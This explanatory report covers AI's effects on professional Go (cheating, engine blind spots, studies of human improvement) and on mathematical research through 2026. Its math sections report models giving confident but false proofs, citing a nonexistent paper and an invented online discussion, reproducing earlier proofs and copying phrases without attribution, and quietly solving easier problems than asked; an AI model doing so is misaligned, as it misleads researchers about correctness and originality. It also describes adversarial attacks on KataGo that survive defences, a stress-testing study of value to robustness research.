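Free programs that beat every professional also make cheating very easy. In 2018 a referee in the online European Team Championship voided an Italian player's results because his moves resembled those of the engine Leela too closely. His team appealed and won. The case showed that resemblance to an engine is only circumstantial evidence. This is still a problem for organisers, and the evidence gets weaker as honest players learn to play more like engines.

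Some professionals have used Go programs to cheat. In 2020 the Korean association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year after she used one in an online game. In 2025 the Chinese association banned a professional for eight years for consulting a program on a phone during a national championship. Unproven suspicion can also do harm. In 2022 a leading Chinese player publicly accused a teammate of cheating, and the Chinese association found no evidence and suspended the accuser.

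Tournament organisers now forbid phones and other devices in the playing room. When important matches moved online during the pandemic, they put cameras on the players. The cameras seem to have deterred most people, perhaps because much of the cheating is casual, though a determined cheat could have got around them.

Little of this protects ordinary online games, where Morse says cheating is "really prevalent". Players often cheat even with no money at stake. Tuesdaybornwhale describes an old acquaintance who had reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made him so strong. His games showed that he was using an engine in every one. Tuesdaybornwhale has met many such players, who seem to believe they are still choosing the moves and learning from them.

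### Prizes, jobs and audiences

The best players can still earn a good living. In June 2026 Wang Xinghao of China received 300 million won (roughly 200,000 US dollars) for winning the LG Cup, a leading international tournament, and the runner-up, Shin Min-jun of Korea, received 100 million. Star News Korea (2026) notes that Wang won his first big world title in 2025 at a new tournament, so sponsors are still funding the game. Shin Jin-seo's prize money exceeded a billion won in each of the four years up to 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*.

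Such sums are evidence that top players can still earn a lot, but not of what a professional ranked two hundredth earns. The number of professionals, several hundred each in Korea, China and Japan, isn't much help either. Their associations admit only a limited number of new ones each year, and most keep the title for life, so the total would stay fairly steady for years even if far fewer children wanted to join.

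Signs of decline are clearer among amateurs and in education, but much of that decline began before AlphaGo. The number of people who play Go in Japan had been falling for decades. Myongji University in Korea opened the first university department of Go in 1997 and stopped admitting students to it in 2025, as fewer young people took up the game. The effect of AI is hard to separate from the effects of video games and low birth rates.

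People still want to watch professionals play. DeepMind put the worldwide audience for Lee's match at more than 200 million, although most came for the novelty and few can have become regular fans. Some Go broadcasts now show a bar with KataGo's estimate of who is winning and by how many points, which helps viewers who can't judge a position. Casual online games between professionals and the Chinese engine FineArt are also popular. FineArt gives its opponents a two-stone head start and, by Morse's estimate, still wins about 90 percent of the time.

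### Weaknesses in the engines

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their best version let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The attack worked reliably even at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any person. Yet the attacking program was a poor Go player, and *Human games*, a page by the same team, reports that Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly.

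People could also learn the attack. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had studied it, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

People already knew that engines had blind spots. A Jane Street post on KataGo describes a famously hard old Go problem that earlier engines could barely analyze because its shapes are so unusual. The usual remedy is to train the engine on the positions it gets wrong, as KataGo's developers did with the ring attack. Morse says the obvious versions of the attack no longer work.

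In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this remedy and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Morse also expects that many weaknesses remain, most of them harder for a person to understand than the ring. He finds hunting for them "kind of boring", since each discovery only makes KataGo stronger. Someone who studies with an engine gets estimates that are usually much better than a professional's but can still be badly wrong.

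### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. According to the Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo's first move was so strange that he thought it was a trick, and he played too cautiously. Later he overcompensated and started a fight in the centre that he could not win.

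In the second game he chose the flying knife, a long corner sequence, because it fills a large area and leaves less room for complications. He had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. He later survived a fight with the engine, which Morse says no one had done before, and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he gave up small amounts of his lead to keep the position simple, and won by 11.5 points.

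In Edaily's *"I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitate AI"* (2026), Shin said afterwards that he had gone back to playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, and that he would like to start at a greater disadvantage next time. Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games. KataGo was better at judging which of the resulting positions was best.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result a surprising and encouraging sign of human ability. The result was remarkable, but nobody expects Shin to win without a handicap. The organisers had also not turned on a setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. The sponsors, wealthy Korean Go fans, hope to hold a match every year and may turn the setting on next time.

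## Whether Go players improved, and what the studies measured

Researchers have used engines to rate the moves in old game records, because results between people can't show whether professionals have become stronger since 2016. If everyone improved equally, win rates and rankings would stay the same. Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in 2026 doesn't show whether they improved either, because nobody played the same match ten years earlier.

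### How an engine scores a move

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and a full game usually runs past 200.

For each move, KataGo chose what it would have played in the same position. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after its own choice and after the move the player actually made. The score, which they call the Decision Quality Index, is

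100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move),

with both chances in percent. Suppose Black would have a 54 percent chance of winning after KataGo's choice but plays a move that leaves 51 percent. The move scores 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. White replies with KataGo's own choice and scores 100. On the next turn Black could keep the 51 percent but plays a move that leaves 49.5, which scores 98.5. Black's average for the two moves is 97.75.

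To compare years, Shin and colleagues took each player's median score and adjusted for differences in players' strength. They expected a gradual improvement over the decades but found almost none for 66 years. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* puts the yearly figures before 2016 within about 0.2 points of zero. The figures rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In the analysis of all the moves together, a typical move scored about 0.6 points higher after superhuman engines arrived than before.

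This is an average over all professionals, and people have read too much into it. The essayist Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players of the past. He corrected this after a reader pointed out that the band on the graph showed the uncertainty in the average, not the spread between players.

### Novel moves

Shin and colleagues measured novelty with a method from chess. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If a game's first six moves matched those of an earlier game but its first seven matched none, its novelty is 60 − 7 = 53. Novelty should fall over time, because a growing collection of games makes it harder to play something new early on. It did fall for decades, then jumped after 2016 and 2017.

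They then estimated how the quality of these novel moves changed compared with all other moves. The table gives the results in points of the quality score, relative to other moves played before the engines arrived.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves were clearly worse than other moves before AlphaGo and only 0.09 points worse on average afterwards. They improved more than known moves but did not become better on average, although Scientific American wrote that novel moves now contribute more than known ones to better scores.

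The title's claim that players improved "by increasing novelty" is harder to support. By this definition a game has only one novel move, so about one move in 60 counts as novel. Even a gain of 1.1 points on that move raises the opening's average by less than 0.02 points, or about 3 percent of the total improvement. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, since every position after the novel move is also new, but the analysis counts the later moves as ordinary. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

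### Memory or understanding

Shin and colleagues tested in five ways whether players had simply memorised the engines' moves, and concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement.

About 40 percent of all moves matched KataGo's choice, and the improvement remained when Shin and colleagues removed them. (Karlsson mistook the 40 percent for the share of the improvement that memory could explain.) Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 percent of games were new by move 21, and in their replies just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty remained when Shin and colleagues counted only novel moves that KataGo would not have chosen. It also remained when they added 600,000 moves from engine games to the older records, so that an opening copied from those games would no longer count as new.

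The competitive player tuesdaybornwhale finds none of this convincing, because Go players memorise sequences for a corner or a side rather than whole boards, and these sequences hardly affect one another early in the game. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, move 7 produced a position that was not in a database of 80,000 games, but at move 36 both players were still using only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. An early position also tends to offer more than ten moves that engines rate almost equally, and strong players know many of them. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice, and the reply to it, may therefore both come from memory.

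This is a good objection to all five tests, since each one checks either for a new whole-board position or for a match with a single best move. It makes the tests inconclusive, but it does not show that the improvement came from memory. Memorised improvement would still have value, since Shin Jin-seo needed a memorised corner sequence to win his second game against KataGo.

### Whether later play improved

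Tuesdaybornwhale also argues that players improved only up to move 60, before the part of the game that usually decides the result, and concludes that engines have had very little effect on human strength. The evidence for that cut-off comes from an earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), which rated 1.3 million moves from games between Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Both before and after AlphaGo's win, players were furthest behind the engine in the middle of the game. After the win they closed some of the gap, but only in each player's first 50 moves.

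The improvement lasted through each player's first 50 moves, or to about move 100, which is nearly halfway through games that averaged 216 moves. The 2023 paper, however, cites these results as covering moves 1 to 60, the same limit used by tuesdaybornwhale, who thinks that local positions become complex and connected after move 60 and so are much harder to play from memory. If so, the gains between moves 60 and 100 probably required some understanding.

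Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement beyond about move 100. They suggest that the middle of a game is too complex, and varies too much between games, for players to learn much from an engine's moves. The score may also miss some improvement, because mistakes barely change the chance of winning once a game is lopsided. A player with a 5 percent chance of winning cannot score below 95, however poor the move. Many late positions are lopsided, so better play in them would hardly affect the average. Rating the same moves by points on the board would be a fairer test of the late game.

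Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that the effect was largest early in the game. They rated 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019, mainly the first 30 moves of each game. Before a strong engine became public, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards, the gap was about 30 percent smaller, and moves at least ten points worse than the engine's choice became a third less common.

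Choi and colleagues also compared younger players with older ones, assuming that the younger ones used engines more. The younger group improved by 0.203 points per move more than the older group over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 more over the first 180. If the whole difference had come from the first 30 moves, the average over 180 would have been one-sixth of 0.203, or about 0.034. Younger players may therefore have improved slightly more than older ones later in the game too, although this calculation ignores games that ended early.

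### What players learned from

The timing suggests that players learned little from watching AlphaGo. Korean professionals barely improved in the year and a half after Lee Sedol's defeat, then improved much faster once Leela Zero came out in October 2017. Shin, Kim and Kim think this is because players could now see the engine's estimates and the replies it expected. Karlsson suspects that the number of engine moves people could now study mattered more. A Go player who replied to him thought both could be true, because players who try out one reply after another also see many positions.

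Another comparison involved South Korean players doing military service, which is mandatory for men and lasts 18 to 24 months. Most players in the army had no powerful computer and little time to study, and their play showed no lasting improvement after Leela Zero's release. But they could enter at most one tournament a month, so there were few games to measure, and they lacked ordinary practice as well as access to engines.

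Choi and colleagues checked whether a weaker program would also have helped. Crazy Stone, which appeared in 2015 and was much weaker than the best professionals, brought no measurable improvement. This makes it less likely that players improved simply because they had gained a convenient opponent to practise against.

### The engine as teacher and judge

Shin and colleagues used the Go engine KataGo in 2023 to measure whether professionals had improved, and Choi and colleagues used another engine, Leela Zero. Professionals also study with engines, so a player who picks up an engine's habits will score better even where those habits are wrong.

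In ordinary openings this is probably a small problem, since an engine that beats every professional should usually be right about which of two moves is better. It is more serious where engines have blind spots, which according to Jane Street include large fights and unusual shapes. The engine's estimate also assumes that both sides will play the rest of the game at an engine's level, so an opening that requires twenty precise replies may be fine for KataGo but a poor choice for a person.

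Choi and colleagues report one result that does not depend on an engine's evaluation of moves. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other differences, they found an increase of 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that. Some of the rest may be due to age rather than engines, because they grouped players by their age in February 2017, and over the next three years many of the younger players were approaching their best years while many of the older ones were past theirs.

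Games against an engine at a fixed handicap would be a better test, because the engine does not improve unless someone changes it. Morse told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo lost only about seven points of his head start over his entire third game against KataGo. Professionals who beat FineArt with the same handicap usually finish with only a point or two of it left. A yearly match would show whether the best player is catching up, if the sponsors did not change KataGo's settings.

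### The size of the improvement

An average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60. The figures from Choi and colleagues similarly add up to about 11 points over the 15 moves each player makes in the first 30.

According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early mistake that loses one point on the board often lowers the engine's estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points. By that rough conversion, the whole improvement in the first 60 moves is worth one or two points on the board. That could decide a close game against an opponent who had not improved, but it cancels out if both players have improved. It is also much smaller than the roughly 18 points that KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo.

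Tuesdaybornwhale is therefore right that, as far as anyone has measured, engines have not transformed human strength. But players have improved, and the improvement lasts longer into the game than the criticism implies. It followed more than six decades in which professional openings had barely improved.

### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved more than older ones, and players in China and Korea more than those in Japan. They explain that older players trust Go programs less and find them harder to use, and that the AlphaGo matches attracted far less interest in Japan. They had no records of how much each player used the programs, so they used age and country as stand-ins for usage.

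Players at every level improved. The gap between their opening moves and the engine's fell by up to 44.8 percent for the top tenth and up to 49.3 percent for the lowest-ranked players, so the openings of weak and strong professionals became slightly closer in quality. An earlier study of chess found that the computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the computers themselves. Go engines were stronger than every human player, so even the best players could learn from them.

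This may not contradict Lee Sedol's view that AI has widened the gap between players, because the figures stop in 2019 and cover only openings, where a weaker professional can copy a good sequence. Lee may have been thinking of the later stages, where a player has to know what to do next. Shin Jin-seo's dominance fits Lee's view, but it is only one case.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Gender Equality?*, a study in *Management Science*, examined a case in which AI trainers replaced some human teachers of a board game that mostly boys play. LSE Business Review's summary indicates that the game was Go. Both boys and girls did better with the AI trainers, and the gap between them narrowed. The trainers received no information about a pupil's sex, so they could not treat girls differently because of it.

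### Whether openings became more alike

A second paper, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight moves in the corner where the players first fought, provided that they took turns there. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of those played. After strong engines became public, the share of the top four rose to 37 percent. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before reached 18.7 percent.

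A second measure squares each pattern's share and adds up the results. If players use four patterns equally often, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing 1 by the sum gives 4, the number of patterns. In the real games, the sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The strongest players changed their openings most. By 2021, ten opening patterns made up 66.8 percent of those that the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players can adopt more of the engines' patterns because they are better at working out the reasons behind them. Professionals also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later game, which they could not prepare in advance.

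*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reached a different conclusion from 118,348 games between people, the earliest from 1600. It measured only the first two moves of each game and treated mirror images and rotations of the board as the same. Professionals have used 256 of the 16,902 possible pairs, and eight pairs make up 90 percent of games. Variety fell from the mid-1980s to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and increased moderately when the engines arrived. The mixture of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo.

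The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the opening. The first two moves usually claim a corner each. Engines did not reduce the number of ways to do that, but they did reduce the number of ways professionals continue once a fight in a corner begins.

The loss of variety in the corners is also compatible with the rise in novelty. Four corners with 20 possible patterns in each allow 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, before counting the different orders in which players can mix the moves. Professionals can therefore keep reaching new positions while playing the same few sequences in each corner. This supports tuesdaybornwhale's complaint about the measure of novelty and makes the jump in novelty poor evidence that players became more creative.

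### Skill, activity and morale

The studies cover skill more than the other two kinds of recovery. "Recovery" is a slightly misleading word for it, because the quality of professional play did not fall when AlphaGo appeared. It stayed level at first, and later rose in roughly the first half of the game. There is no good evidence either way about the second half.

Beheim's collection has about 3,500 professional games a year from 2016 to 2024, compared with about 2,400 a year from 1992 to 2015. Professional competition evidently did not collapse, although the increase may partly reflect more thorough record-keeping. The counts do not cover amateurs or anyone's earnings.

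The game records don't measure morale. An engine can score every recorded move Lee Sedol played up to his retirement in 2019, but the records don't include his reasons for leaving. He played no official games after that, so the averages for later years cover only the players who stayed.

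## From suggested conjectures to solved problems, 2021 to April 2026

A few mathematicians got ideas from the programs that had surpassed human Go players. One of them, Adam Wagner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Tel Aviv University, had read about DeepMind's game-playing programs and wondered whether similar training could refute conjectures. By early 2026, AI systems were writing complete proofs of research-level statements. Most of the problems they had solved were minor, and it was often hard to tell whether a solution was new.

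### Learning by trial and reward

Wagner treated building a graph as a game. A graph with 19 points has 171 possible lines, and a neural network goes through them one at a time, giving a probability for including each. The program draws each line with that probability and scores the graph only when it is finished. It builds many graphs, keeps the ones with the best scores, adjusts the network to make the choices behind them more likely, and repeats the process. The network starts with no information about the problem, so Wagner could work on a different conjecture by changing little more than the scoring rule.

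One of the conjectures that Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, tested was that every connected graph with n points, where n is at least 3, satisfies

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

Here μ is the largest number of lines in the graph that have no endpoints in common, and λ is the graph's largest eigenvalue, a number that depends on which points are joined. The program searched for a graph with the smallest possible λ + μ. After a few hours on an ordinary computer, it reached a graph with two hubs, each joined to eight points of its own, and one more point joined to both hubs. Every line touches a hub, so μ is 2. Since λ is √10, the sum is about 5.16, below the minimum of 5.24 that the conjecture requires.

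Wagner then learned that someone had already refuted this conjecture with a graph of 600 points. He thought it was probably true for graphs with up to 18 points, but *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) gave a counterexample with 18.

For another conjecture, the program ran for days and came close to a counterexample but didn't find one. Its best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle, and Wagner varied that shape himself until he had a counterexample with 203 points. He said in Quanta Magazine's *In New Math Proofs, Artificial Intelligence Plays to Win* that none of the conjectures he had refuted was "super-important".

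### Patterns that suggest conjectures

The same year, DeepMind worked with Geordie Williamson in Sydney and with Marc Lackenby and András Juhász in Oxford on a way to help mathematicians form conjectures. They trained a neural network to predict one mathematical quantity from others. If it predicted well on cases outside its training data, the quantities were probably related, and the mathematicians could look for the reason.

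Williamson's problem concerned permutations, the ways of shuffling a list. Each suitably ordered pair of permutations has a graph and a polynomial attached to it. An old conjecture is that the graph alone determines the polynomial, but nobody knew how to calculate the polynomial from the graph. According to *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), the idea was that if a neural network could easily do this, perhaps people could too. Williamson and his colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients, then calculated how much each prediction changed when they slightly changed each input. The inputs with a large effect gave them clues to the relationship, which led them to conjecture a formula.

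In Lackenby and Juhász's work on knots, a neural network learned to predict a knot's signature from measurements of the curved space around the knot. The signature is a whole number that mathematicians can work out from a drawing of the knot. The network helped the two mathematicians identify the few measurements that mattered most. They combined these into a new quantity, conjectured how closely it followed the signature, found counterexamples to their first version, and proved a corrected one.

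### Evolving programs

DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used a language model to write short programs that build mathematical objects. Its best-known result concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three points in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The goal is to find a cap set with as many points as possible. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, far too many to try every selection.

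FunSearch used a fixed procedure that added points in order of priority, and the language model wrote only the function that set the priorities. A computer ran each version and counted the points. FunSearch then gave the model some of the best functions and prompted it to write a better one. Eventually it built a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

People can also learn more from a short program than from a list of 512 points. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the researchers read the code for a variant of the problem and noticed that the program treated positions the same if their numbers had the same remainder when divided by 4. They used this symmetry to narrow later searches.

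AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and evolves whole programs, up to hundreds of lines long. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it on 67 problems with Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians, including Wagner. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The team spent a day or two on each result, which Gómez-Serrano thought might have taken a specialist a few months. They also found that encouragement in the instructions, such as "You can do this", helped, but they do not know why.

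In October 2025 Williamson and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations that scored high on a certain measure of complexity. It produced about 50 lines of code overnight. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of 2. When they worked out why, the mathematicians recognised enormous high-dimensional cubes inside the graphs. They had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for cubes, and no one had noticed them in about 50 years of study.

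FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Wagner's program all need a computer to score each attempt. Most theorems are about infinitely many cases, and an unfinished proof has no obvious score. Companies first used school competition problems to test whether AI could write proofs.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four and scored 28 out of 42, the level of a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days, while students get nine hours for all six problems.

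At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five problems and scored 35, a gold-medal score. Both wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists graded OpenAI's.

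Mathematicians disagreed about what this meant for research, though few had expected it so soon. An Olympiad problem has a short solution that somebody already knows. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto observed that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought there was obviously no clear prospect of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

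Others reacted by trying the models on their own work. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, also at UCLA, asked ChatGPT a question from 1983 about whether a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down or can overshoot forever. The model kept producing wrong proofs, but many contained correct steps. Ryu checked each proof and put the correct parts into his next question. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and of the full statement a few days later. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was more reserved, writing that November that models saved him time on small questions but had not yet made a decisive contribution to his research.

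### The "unsolved" Erdős problems

The next dispute was about which problems were still open. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes from his own money for many of them. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track them. By autumn 2025 it listed about a thousand, and "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper that solved the problem.

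That October the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5, then the company's newest model, had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, described these as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he personally had not known about. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had merely scraped its answers off the internet.

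But some of the searches were very hard, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes. The solution to problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. A published review of that paper had missed the remark, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős. A keyword search would probably not have found either. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea to problem 848, and Sellke and a colleague settled the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from three people on Bloom's site.

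Bubeck and colleagues also describe how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave several false arguments, one of which relied on an online discussion that never took place, and then an elegant correct proof. The two were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. When GPT-5 Pro was later asked the same question in a new session, it named Alon's paper. A model that is good at finding sources can therefore still reproduce one without citing it, so authors have to search the literature separately before claiming a result is new.

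### The first new solutions

In December 2025 two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had dropped out of college. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier.

On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user found the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős himself. Barreto had now made this mistake twice and asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature.

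By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a Lean proof, which left little doubt that it was correct. It was harder to establish that AI had done the work and that nobody had solved the problem before. Some people thought one of the outputs relied on a person's mathematical observation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this a misunderstanding and notes that Tao vouched for the result's autonomy. KoishiChan, a forum member with a good record of finding old solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved, looked for an earlier solution and found none. Mathematicians on the site then accepted the proof as the first autonomous solution of an open Erdős problem, although the search could not rule out an earlier one.

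Problem 728 was minor, and familiar methods were enough to solve it. AI solved several more problems that month, and one of them, problem 397, turned out to have appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad.

Google DeepMind also used an AI system to work through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the system settled 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding old ones. Quanta Magazine later counted four new solutions and nine old ones, perhaps because somebody had found an earlier solution to one more problem. Since most of the 13 had already been solved, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for solving open problems.

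Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions in these months came from hobbyists and students using public models, rather than from companies with stronger internal models. He did not think highly of most of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many were obscure, forgotten until the website made them popular, and solvable with slight changes to well-known techniques. They also repeat Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. Barreto and Price tried problems in batches, so their few solutions are weak evidence of how often the model would solve a problem picked at random.

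Price says that he does not know enough mathematics to check the proofs he gets, so he relies on Barreto to find experts who will. This worked very well for problem 1196, and the two are co-authors of a May 2026 paper on it with Tao and other established mathematicians. But Bloom was also seeing papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors had used AI to find the proof, check it and write it up. He told Quanta Magazine that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

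### First Proof

A fairer test needed problems that people had already solved but whose solutions no model could have seen. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten such problems on 5 February. Each came from the research of one of the 11 organisers, who had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The organisers posted their encrypted solutions online and released the key on 13 February. Anyone could enter, as long as people supplied no mathematical ideas.

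The organisers set no formal marking scheme and did not call the ten questions a benchmark, partly because there were so few. Each organiser commented on the best answers from their own trials with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and other specialists discussed the entries online.

The two models wrote confident proofs for nearly every question, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Both were closely related to published work. Question 9 extended a theorem that Joe Kileel, who wrote the question, had published in 2024. Tammy Kolda, who wrote question 10, planned to borrow from the model's answer, which was faster than the method she had worked out. When she searched for the answer's main idea, she found it in a 2016 paper that the model had not cited.

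Several wrong answers were correct solutions to easier problems. Question 2 asked for a single function that worked in every case, but in some attempts the model chose a different function for each case, which mathematicians already knew how to do. Question 3 asked for a random process with a particular long-run behaviour and ruled out using the formula for that behaviour to construct it, but the models used the formula anyway. In one answer to question 5, a model attributed the result to a paper that does not exist. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set question 8, knew that the answers to it must have a gap, but had to read one closely to find where.

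The companies did better with unreleased systems. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten answers were probably right, then withdrew its answer to question 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it for more detail after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. This human help makes it hard to call the answers autonomous.

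Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the research system that had worked on the Erdős problems, worked without help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of it and afterwards picked the better answer to each question. Both versions gave no answer to four of the questions, which saved experts from reading four bad proofs. A majority of the experts the team consulted accepted the other six. The vote on question 8 was five to two. All seven experts thought some steps were sketchy and none found an error, but they disagreed about whether fixing those steps counted as a minor revision.

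If these assessments are right, the two companies together solved eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3. The first reports, written before anyone had vetted the entries, were much less favourable. Litt had expected two or three correct solutions from public models. Barreto was disappointed, while Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were in shock. Abouzaid thought the correct answers had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics.

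The organisers ran a stricter second round in late May and June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university programs built on public models. Each system had one attempt at each of ten new questions. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven questions, at least one answer was good enough to publish with minor revisions or none. One proof, on equations with random terms, took a new approach that impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on one geometry question.

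The referees often found that answers worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest ones as "standard arguments". Several answers to one question copied phrases and even labels from an earlier paper by the person who set it, without citing the paper. The organisers said they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human author. Lean would not have caught the copying, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Human referees did, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that somebody would have to repeat all the refereeing for every new system.

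## Well-known conjectures settled by AI, May to August 2026

Most of the questions in First Proof were lemmas that few people outside their fields had heard of. In May 2026, shortly before the second round began, an OpenAI model settled a problem that Noga Alon said every specialist in combinatorial geometry had thought about.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbours one unit away, and every pair involves two points.

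A finer grid gives more pairs at distance one. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, five steps along a row or column cover one unit. Three steps in one direction and four in the other also end one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each inner point now has 12 others at distance one, and the grid has about 6n such pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each inner point has 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in more ways. By choosing such spacings, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent approaches 1.

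He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, every large enough set of n points should have fewer than n^1.001 pairs. He could only prove an upper limit of about n^(3/2), which other mathematicians lowered to n^(4/3) in 1984.

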